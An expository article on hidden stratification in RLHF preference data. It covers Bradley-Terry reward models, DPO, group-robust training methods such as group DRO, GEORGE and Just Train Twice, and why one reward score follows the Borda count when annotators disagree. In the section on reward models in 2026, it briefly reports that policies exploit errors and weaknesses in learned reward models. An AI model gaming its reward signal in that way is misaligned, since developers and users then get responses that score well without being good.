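# Hidden stratification in preference data and its effect on reward models

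## How reward models are trained and how unrecorded groups arise

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. To train one, developers of AI assistants have people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, then adjust the model until preferred responses tend to score higher. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

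Preference judgements come from many people and cover many kinds of prompt, and the data often don't record who judged what. Hidden stratification, a term from medical imaging, means that the data contain groups that the labels don't record and on which a model performs very differently. A reward model could judge most of its data accurately and a minority badly with little effect on its average accuracy, the usual measure of quality. How much this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on the kind of group.

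### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator, a person or an AI system, preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts an apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors "have to deal with it". The annotator prefers the apology. Nearly everyone would make the same choice, so the example is clear but rather unlike the pairs that cause problems.

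Turning labels into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives the true value of each response plus a random error, and picks whichever seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. Under this assumption,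 disagreement is noise around one shared scale of value, so the formula has no term for differences in what people want.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the training loss from the same formula. The developer takes a language model, attaches a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

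averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so confident mistakes cost the most. Each pair carries the same weight, whoever labelled it. Minimising the mean error over all examples in this way is average-loss training, known in statistics as empirical risk minimisation.

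The language model that learns from the scores is called the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

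where KL measures how far the two sets of output probabilities have drifted apart and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This has a consequence for disagreement. Say 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the reward model reproduces that split perfectly, with a score lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 58. If the two responses started out equally likely, A now appears some 98 times for every 2 appearances of B.

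Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It solves the same equation backwards, expressing the score of a response through how much more likely the policy makes it than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

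DPO uses the same preference pairs and Bradley-Terry assumption, so unrecorded groups in the data can also affect a policy trained with DPO.

### What reward models still do in 2026

Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, since a program is consistent and costs little to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors the policy can exploit. It reserves learned reward models for questions no program can settle, such as whether a response is helpful. In the September 2026 revision of the textbook, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the work done on a language model after its initial training.

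It is hard to say how large a part RLHF plays in training the most advanced systems because, as Lambert notes, their makers have not released full details. NVIDIA publishes more, and its report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a larger model, Super, trained with both automatic checks and RLHF. NVIDIA trained several specialised "teacher" models and then merged their skills into one. The teacher trained with RLHF handled 20% of the prompts in the first merging stage and 30% in the next, which concentrated on chat quality and vision. The smaller model, Lightning, was trained with automatic checks but had no RLHF stage.

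Reward models have also changed in form. The one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is generative, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring each. NVIDIA built it at large scale after observing that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. Other developers combine reward models with automatic checks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes building an in-house corporate assistant, found that adding a reward-model penalty to automatic checks helped against poor answers that passed the checks.

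*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) moves further from the classic design by dropping the conventional reward model, with its extensive human labelling, for hard-to-check tasks. The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by written rubrics, and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. This reduces the reliance on large preference datasets but does not end it. AI judges learn from annotations too, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, although in its experiments a stronger AI judge supplied them. The concern about unrecorded groups therefore applies to a narrower part of training than it did in 2023, chiefly helpfulness, tone and other matters of judgement, on which people differ.

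### Prompt groups and annotator groups

Here, a group is any subpopulation of the data. Prompt groups and annotator groups require different remedies. A prompt group consists of comparisons about one kind of prompt or response, such as a language, topic or dialect. An annotator group consists of comparisons made by people who share preferences that others do not.

The text usually shows which prompt group a pair belongs to. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example that an ideal summary is more concise than an ideal piece of creative writing. The type of task matters here because it changes which response is better. If it only added the same amount to both responses' scores, that amount would cancel out of the difference and do no harm. A reward model can in principle learn a separate rule for each type of task, since the prompt shows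 which rule applies. When it doesn't, the likely causes are too few examples or a training process that learned only the majority group's rule, and more data or different training may fix the problem.

When the unrecorded groups are groups of annotators, two people can read the same text and give opposite labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which hurts the students who need it. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and all prefer other content, while all low-income users prefer the grant. A reward model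 that ranks the grant lower would match 80% of the labels overall but none of the labels from low-income users.

On pairs where two groups always disagree, the model's accuracies for the two groups must add up to 100%, because it gives each response one score and one response in each pair has to score higher. More data of the same sort or a bigger model would not change this. Improvement requires either information about who is asking or an output richer than a single score.

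Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects a preference label but is not given to the reward model as input. They prove that a reward model trained without it ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Hidden context overlaps with hidden stratification but is not the same. For example, a model may perform badly on prompts in a rare language. If nobody recorded the language, this is hidden stratification without hidden context, because the language is present in the input. An annotator's brief lapse of attention is hidden context under the broad definition, but it doesn't create a group. Annotator groups arise from persistent disagreement, which comes from stable differences between people and would reappear if they judged the same pair again a week later.

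Real data can mix the two kinds of group, because people often write the prompts they then judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than lay users and also prefer more detailed, technical answers. A reward model trained on their comparisons may learn to reward jargon whenever a question is specialised, although the preference for jargon comes from the experts and not from the type of question. Because the prompt is an unreliable clue to the annotator group, a lay user who asks a specialised question then gets an answer suited to an expert.

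### Why the average hides the failure

Developers commonly test a reward model on preference pairs held back from training and count how often it scores the chosen response higher. In a hypothetical example, a developer compares two versions of a reward model on 1,000 test pairs, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one.

| Pairs | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (900) | 80% (720 correct) | 82% (738 correct) |
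| Small group (100) | 45% (45 correct) | 30% (30 correct) |
| All (1,000) | 76.5% (765 correct) | 76.8% (768 correct) |

Version 2 looks slightly better overall but is much worse for the small group, where version 1 was already less accurate than a coin toss. At 30% accuracy, the model usually ranks that group's responses in the wrong order, so a policy trained on its scores would move away from what these people want.

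With a 90–10 split, a one-point gain in accuracy on the large group offsets a nine-point drop on the small one in the overall average. If a group makes up 1% of the pairs, a drop from 80% to zero on that group would lower average accuracy by 0.8 points, less than the sampling error on a test of this size (about 1.3 points). Average-loss training weights the groups by the same shares, so it can favor version 2 for the same reason the developer does.

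Worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group it predicts least accurately, would reveal the problem by falling from 45% to 30%. But computing it requires knowing which group each pair belongs to, which the dataset does not record. Even with that information, a low figure would be hard to interpret, because the model may have learned other people's preferences or the group's own labels may be too noisy for any model to predict well.

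### Where the groups come from

Recruitment is the most obvious source of unrecorded groups. As the Pell Grant example shows, whichever group is over-represented among the annotators determines which way the average leans. Differing instructions are another source. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues study, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in another they chose the less harmful one. The same person could favour opposite responses to a dangerous request under the two instructions. Once a developer pools the parts, the input does not show which instruction the annotator was given.

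Merging whole datasets can have the same effect on a larger scale, and it is current practice. For the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA combined the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, part of a collection of votes from Arena (a public site where visitors compare anonymous AI responses), and a synthetic safety dataset. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the mixture. Neither description shows that the sources conflict, but there is little reason to expect visitors to a public website and the makers of a synthetic safety dataset to mean the same thing by "better". The later reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* can take written principles in its input and judge responses by them, so the criterion is no longer hidden context when a developer supplies those principles.

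Uneven coverage of languages and topics in the data creates prompt groups. A language with a few hundred pairs in a dataset of a hundred thousand has almost no influence on the average loss.

### The kinds of evidence

To show that hidden stratification harms a reward model, a study needs preference data that record the groups, a reward model trained without that record, and the model's accuracy for each group. Much of the research has only some of these. Studies of image and text classifiers have known groups and clear outcomes, but classification usually has a correct answer, whereas two annotators who disagree may both be right about what they want. Mathematical results describe how a single score must behave when preferences are mixed, and what anonymous comparisons can reveal about the people who made them, but they rest on assumptions that real annotators may not meet. Datasets that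 keep annotators' identities can show how much stable disagreement exists, but that alone doesn't show how a reward model handles it.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers hide a known group from the reward model and measure the damage. These experiments show what can happen at the group size and degree of conflict the researchers chose. Audits test publicly released reward models on groups the auditor thought to look for. Trials of methods that search for unlabelled groups, or that train a model to protect its worst-served group, help show whether the problem can be repaired without knowing the groups in advance.

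## Evidence from image and text classifiers

Hidden stratification is easiest to study in classifiers, models that sort images or texts into labelled classes, because researchers can usually say which group an example belongs to and which label is correct. The term, the standard training remedies and most of the benchmarks come from this work. It applies fairly directly to groups of prompts, but the comparison fails for groups of annotators because it depends on each example having one correct label.

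### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The term "hidden stratification" comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). Labels in medical image datasets are coarse. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different, so a model can recognise the common types, score well overall and miss the rare ones. Serious diseases also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the missed cases may be the ones that matter most.

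Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. In schema completion, an expert lists the groups in advance and labels the test images accordingly, which works only for groups the expert thinks of. In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern and may overlook a group with few examples. Algorithmic measurement searches for groups automatically, usually by clustering, and checks whether any cluster has an unusually high error rate. It can find only groups that are separated in the features used for clustering.

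Their most striking result came from auditing the errors of a model that read chest X-rays for 14 conditions. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the condition above a randomly chosen image without it, which is similar to a reward model's accuracy on pairs. The AUC was 0.94 for lungs with a drain and 0.77 for lungs without one, so the model had apparently learned to detect the drain. The overall AUC was 0.87, but about 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so this figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated.

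The team used schema completion to check a hip-fracture model that had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of fractures overall. It detected 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which occur in the neck of the thigh bone. Both shortfalls are statistically significant, but they rest on few cases. The model missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures.

The paper proposes four causes of poor performance on a group: the group is rare, its labels are inaccurate, its distinguishing features are subtle, or the model relies on a spurious correlation such as the drain. Rarity alone doesn't always lead to poor performance. In a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, only 11% of images showed metal hardware, yet the model's AUC for them was 0.98, against 0.91 overall, because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease was far more common (43%), but the model's AUC for it was only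 0.76. The dataset's labels marked just 60% of those cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from labels that were often wrong.

Clustering gave mixed results. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of a high-error cluster and 84% of a low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. Among the bone and joint images, the two clusters had similar rates of hardware (29% and 26%) and degenerative disease (12% and 8%).

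### Hard groups and rare groups

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, sort the causes of poor subgroup performance by whether a change in training could fix them. Some groups are inherently hard because their examples overlap with those of another class, so no model of the given type can classify them all correctly, however much data it has. Formally, the inherent hardness of a task is the lowest worst-group error that any available model can achieve. For other groups, the cause is imbalance. A model that classifies them accurately exists, but training on average loss doesn't find it because the group contributes too little to the average.

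A toy example in the paper shows how imbalance between groups can cause errors on the small ones. Each example has two coordinates. The positive class has a large group around (4, 4) and a small one around (−4, 2), while the negative class has a large group around (−4, −4) and a small one around (4, −2). The sign of the second coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly. But when the large groups dominate, average-loss training of a simple linear model learns to add the two coordinates, since this moves the large groups farthest from the decision boundary. The small positive group then scores −4 + 2 = −2, which puts it on the wrong side. As the small groups' share of the data approaches zero, the model's accuracy on them also approaches zero.

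Training to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss produces a different rule, which multiplies the first coordinate by −1 and the second by 4. This gives both positive groups a score of 12, with a negligible drop in performance on the large groups. When a group is inherently hard, no such rule exists.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is the standard method when the groups are known. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

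$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of example $i$, $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed how to make this work for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After an example from group $g$, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. A group with high losses therefore gains influence on the updates until the model improves on it.

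Three datasets are now standard in this research. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MultiNLI is a text dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions, so a model can learn to treat them as signs of contradiction and misclassify the sentence pairs where they are not.

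At first, group DRO did no better than average-loss training on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and once the loss is near zero for every group, group DRO has no worst group to prioritise. The failures appear only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on parameter size to stop the network from memorising the training set. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA then rose to 86.7% with group DRO, but fell to 37.8% with average-loss training under the same penalty. On Waterbirds, they gained a further six points by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, because small groups are easier to overfit.

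Giving small groups a larger fixed weight is simpler than group DRO and came close to matching it on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below both average-loss training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Sagawa and colleagues think the fixed weights overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

### GEORGE

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and under hidden stratification those labels are missing. Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, estimates them without ever using the true groups. It first trains an ordinary classifier to minimize average loss. It then takes the features the classifier computes just before its final output, compresses them to fewer dimensions and clusters them within each class. An automatic criterion chooses the number of clusters. Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, so GEORGE also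 splits clusters further and keeps the pieces that look distinct. Finally, it trains a new classifier with group DRO, treating each cluster as a group, and selects the version that performs best on its worst cluster.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. The CelebA result was still far below the 89.3% that group DRO achieved with the true groups. Much of that shortfall came from the features used for clustering. Clustering features from a separate, general-purpose image model instead raised CelebA accuracy to 87.3%. On the other datasets, those features gave worse results than the classifier's own, and the method offers no way to tell in advance which features to use.

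On a set of skin-lesion images, neither GEORGE nor group DRO with the true groups improved the worst group's AUC, as would be expected if that group's lesions are inherently hard to classify. GEORGE's clustering still separated out, in 70% of runs, a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% of the images were of biopsied lesions, although the researchers had not told it which lesions had been biopsied.

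The clusters only roughly matched the true groups. In Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained about 91% of them, but they made up only about 19% of the cluster, against 5% of all waterbirds. The figures for blond men in CelebA were 88% and 14%. This dilution matters more for measurement than for training, because the easy examples in a cluster raise its accuracy, while giving a mixed cluster more weight in training still gives more weight to the rare group inside it.

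| Dataset and training | Overall accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average-loss | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Waterbirds, GEORGE | 95.7% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| CelebA, average-loss | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA, GEORGE | 94.6% | 70.8% | 53.7% |

With average-loss training, accuracy was higher on the worst cluster than on the true worst group, by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 16.4 on CelebA. The clusters still revealed a problem, since the worst CelebA cluster had an accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 95.7% overall. They are less reliable for measuring the worst group's accuracy, which they can also underestimate. With the general-purpose features, the worst CelebA cluster had an accuracy of 33.9%, below the true worst group's 40.3%.

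### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a classifier's mistakes instead of clusters. They train a classifier briefly, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second classifier on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times. They expect a briefly trained model to learn the easy shortcut first, so its mistakes should include most of the examples on which the shortcut fails.

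The list of mistakes is no purer than GEORGE's clusters. On Waterbirds, it included 87.5% of the worst group's examples, but these made up 19.1% of the list. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the list. The particular examples seem to matter little as long as the mix of groups stays the same. When Liu and colleagues replaced every listed Waterbirds example with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy went from 86.7% to 86%.

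A method that puts all the weight on the examples with the highest current loss did much worse than Just Train Twice on both image datasets, partly because the set of highest-loss examples kept changing and often contained few members of the worst group.

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training but needs them for tuning. The researchers chose the length of the first training run and the number of repeats by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small (119 labelled images were enough for Waterbirds), but somebody has to know which groups to label. This also complicates comparisons with GEORGE, which selects its final model without true group labels. When Sohoni and colleagues selected by true worst-group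 accuracy, GEORGE's result on Waterbirds rose from 76.2% to 83.8%.

### Simple rebalancing

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reran these methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* with a more thorough search of settings, trying up to 50 per method on each dataset and running each five times. They added a second text dataset, CivilComments, which Liu and colleagues had also used. Models trained on it judge whether online comments are toxic, and they tend to make mistakes on comments that mention a demographic group. The table compares worst-group accuracy in the original tests of Just Train Twice and in the rerun.

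| Dataset | Average-loss, original | Just Train Twice, original | Group DRO, original | Average-loss, rerun | Just Train Twice, rerun | Group DRO, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.9% |

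Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage, mainly because average-loss training did much better on the image datasets. Both studies selected models by worst-group accuracy, so the wider search is the most likely explanation. Sampling the classes equally often, which requires no group labels in training, averaged 76.2% over the four datasets, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice.

When group labels were available, discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest averaged 78.8%, close to group DRO's 80.5%. On Waterbirds, this left only 224 training images but gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, the highest in the rerun. Group DRO kept a clear lead only on MultiNLI, where it beat the next-best method by 8.4 points. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for one type of classifier, equalising group sizes can lower worst-group error when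 the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

The rerun also found that group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training one. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible conclusion in a larger comparison, *Change is Hard*, for which they trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They found that the algorithms helped with some kinds of group imbalance and not others. They also found that selecting the model with the best accuracy on its worst class can partly substitute for having group labels. They warn against treating worst-group accuracy as the only goal, since raising it can lower other measures, such as the share of a model's predictions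 for a class that are correct.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly confirmed that the gains come from balancing the groups. A popular method keeps a trained network's features and retrains only its last layer on held-out data, and it sometimes improved worst-group accuracy even when nobody had balanced the groups in those data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data, but not when they were equally unbalanced. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the improvement came from how networks arrange their features. Two variants that appear to need no group labels balance the groups indirectly, one by equalising classes and the other by giving more weight to examples the first model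 handled badly.

These methods also still depend on labelled validation data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) criticizes researchers for still evaluating many of them as if all the relevant groups were known at validation time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, studied medical images that lack records of age, sex or equipment. Their system, CAPRA, predicts these attributes from the image and corrects its predictions using a small set of images with complete records. It then passes the estimated groups to an existing training method. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 combinations of training method and dataset, by about one to 18 points, though accuracy averaged over the classes fell in four. The exception was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, which scored 77.7% without the estimated groups and 74.5% with them. The approach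 suits groups that someone can name in advance and that can be detected in the image.

Recent evidence is weaker for text, which is closer to preference data than images are. In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) compared several methods on disaster-related tweets, business reviews and hate speech, grouped respectively by disaster, company and targeted community.

| Method | Disaster tweets | Business reviews | Hate speech |
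|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 69.5% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Group DRO | 71.5% | 76.7% | 54.9% |
| GEORGE | 70.4% | 78.8% | 56.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 68.7% | 79.4% | 52.0% |
| AIA² | 71.8% | 80.9% | 57.7% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over five runs. The comparison did not include average-loss training, so the closest thing to a plain baseline is focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples and uses no groups. GEORGE beat focal loss on all three datasets, but by at most 2.1 points. Group DRO and Just Train Twice each did worse than focal loss on at least one dataset. The new method, AIA², clusters the texts and has a language model write extra examples where a cluster has too few with a given label. It had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, 0.3 to 1.5 points above the next-best method. Two of the test sets have about 1,500 examples spread over eight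 or ten groups, so differences of a point or two mean little. None of the methods came close to the gains of 30 points or more in early tests on CelebA, where researchers had chosen the groups because a single strong shortcut separated them.

### Why a gap in accuracy shows up in the features

Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a classifier is more accurate on one group than on another in the same class, the two groups' features must be distributed differently, so clustering the features may separate them. A classifier's prediction depends only on its features, so if the features were identically distributed, the classifier would make the same mix of predictions for both groups. Because every example in the class has the same correct label, its accuracy on the two groups would then be equal.

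Their example is a class with two equally large groups, on which the model is 90% and 60% accurate. Dividing the class into examples the model got right and examples it got wrong partly separates the groups, because 60% of the correct examples come from the first group and 80% of the mistakes come from the second. Guessing the first group for correct examples and the second for mistakes would be right 65% of the time. In general, for two equally large groups, the success rate is 50% plus half the gap in accuracy.

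This guarantee is modest, and it is weaker for small groups. If the group with 60% accuracy made up 5% of the class, as waterbirds on land do among waterbirds, it would account for 17% of the mistakes. The low purity of GEORGE's clusters and the Just Train Twice lists is therefore unsurprising. The argument also doesn't imply a distinct cluster, since a slight shift in the features is enough to produce a gap.

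In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) go further and argue that networks learn to ignore irrelevant detail, so their features often suppress the irregularities that cause failures. They clustered X-rays by the balance of fine and coarse detail in the image rather than by the model's features, and the model's AUC varied up to nearly twice as much across these clusters as across random ones. A gap in accuracy must still correspond to some difference in the features, but that difference may be too small for clustering to detect. This limit also applies to later slice-discovery tools that search a model's features.

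The argument also applies to prompt groups when annotators broadly agree. A reward model that has learned to favour long responses would fail on requests for summaries, much as a bird classifier fails on unusual backgrounds. Better-balanced training data could help.

However, class balancing, the simplest remedy for classifiers, does not help with preference data. It works on CelebA because the worst-performing group belongs to a rare class, blond hair. Preference pairs have no rare class, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and swapping them reverses the label. A developer can therefore make both labels equally common without meaningfully changing the data. Selecting a model by its accuracy on the worst class fails for the same reason.

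### Why the argument fails for annotator groups

Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same 1,000 pairs and disagree on every one, and a reward model always agrees with the first group. The model makes the same prediction for both groups, because the pairs and therefore their features are identical, but its accuracy is 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. Without a shared right answer, equal features no longer imply equal accuracy, and clustering the pairs would reveal nothing about who judged them.

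The labels do carry some information about the annotators. Someone who chose against the model's ranking is more likely to belong to the group it serves badly, so a method that uses labels as well as features could pick out some of that group's comparisons. Picking them out helps less than it might seem. In the Pell Grant example, with its 80–20 split, a first model's mistakes would be exactly the comparisons from the low-income users, so Just Train Twice would find the group perfectly, compared with a purity of 19% in Waterbirds.

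It would then repeat those comparisons, say five times each. The second model would train on 100 comparisons in favour of the grant for every 80 against, so it would rank the grant higher. Accuracy would rise from zero to 100% for low-income users but fall from 100% to zero for everyone else, so worst-group accuracy would still be zero. Repeating the comparisons four times each would produce a tie, and accuracy would be at chance for both groups.

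When two groups have opposite preferences on the same pairs, the problem is what Sohoni and colleagues call inherent hardness, although it looks like imbalance because one group is smaller. The two groups' accuracies on these pairs add up to 100%, so worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Group DRO, which researchers have since applied to preference data, has the same limit. Sohoni and colleagues name two ways around inherent hardness, a more flexible model and inputs that contain more information, but only the second can help here.

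## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

When annotators disagree about a pair, the training loss determines whose choices the reward model's scores will match. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that tends to favour responses many people find acceptable. The rule does not directly account for how strongly anyone feels, and its ranking can depend on which other responses the annotators saw.

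### The Borda count theorem

The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning a comparison. For a prompt with $n$ candidate responses,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of all annotators who choose $a$ over $b$. The theorem states that the trained model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count.

This can go against a majority, as in an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs. The table shows how much each of three groups in a population values three responses.

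| Share of people | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Everyone picks the response they value more. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, and B wins 90% of its comparisons with C. Averaging each response's win rates gives Borda counts of 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C, so the reward model ranks B first. But a majority prefers A to each of the others, and A's average value is more than twice B's.

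No three scores can reproduce all these percentages under the Bradley-Terry model. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. They predict that A beats B 46% of the time, A beats C 74% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel for each response. For instance, A's predicted win rate is the average of 46% and 74%, or 60%, which matches its actual win rate.

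The proof rests on this cancellation. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of opponents the model predicts $a$ will beat, and the right side is the number $a$ actually beats, on average. If we count a comparison of each response with itself as half a win, every response has the same set of opponents. Against that set, the predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

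Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on ranking tournament players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). All three assumed that the Bradley-Terry model correctly described the results. For RLHF, the case that matters is when the model is incorrect because people want different things.

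### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of every pair of responses, and a model that can give each response any score. Equal sampling is the easiest assumption to drop, and Halpern and colleagues prove a version in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO follows the same ranking, in that the response with the highest Borda count has the largest rise in probability relative to the starting policy.

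The theorem's assumption that a model can give any response any score is harder to drop. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for models that apply a single set of weights to fixed features of each response. In some constructed cases, such a model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers it, because the weights that best fit most of the comparisons get that pair wrong. The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, so the theorem describes what a flexible model tends towards but doesn't guarantee how any particular model will behave.

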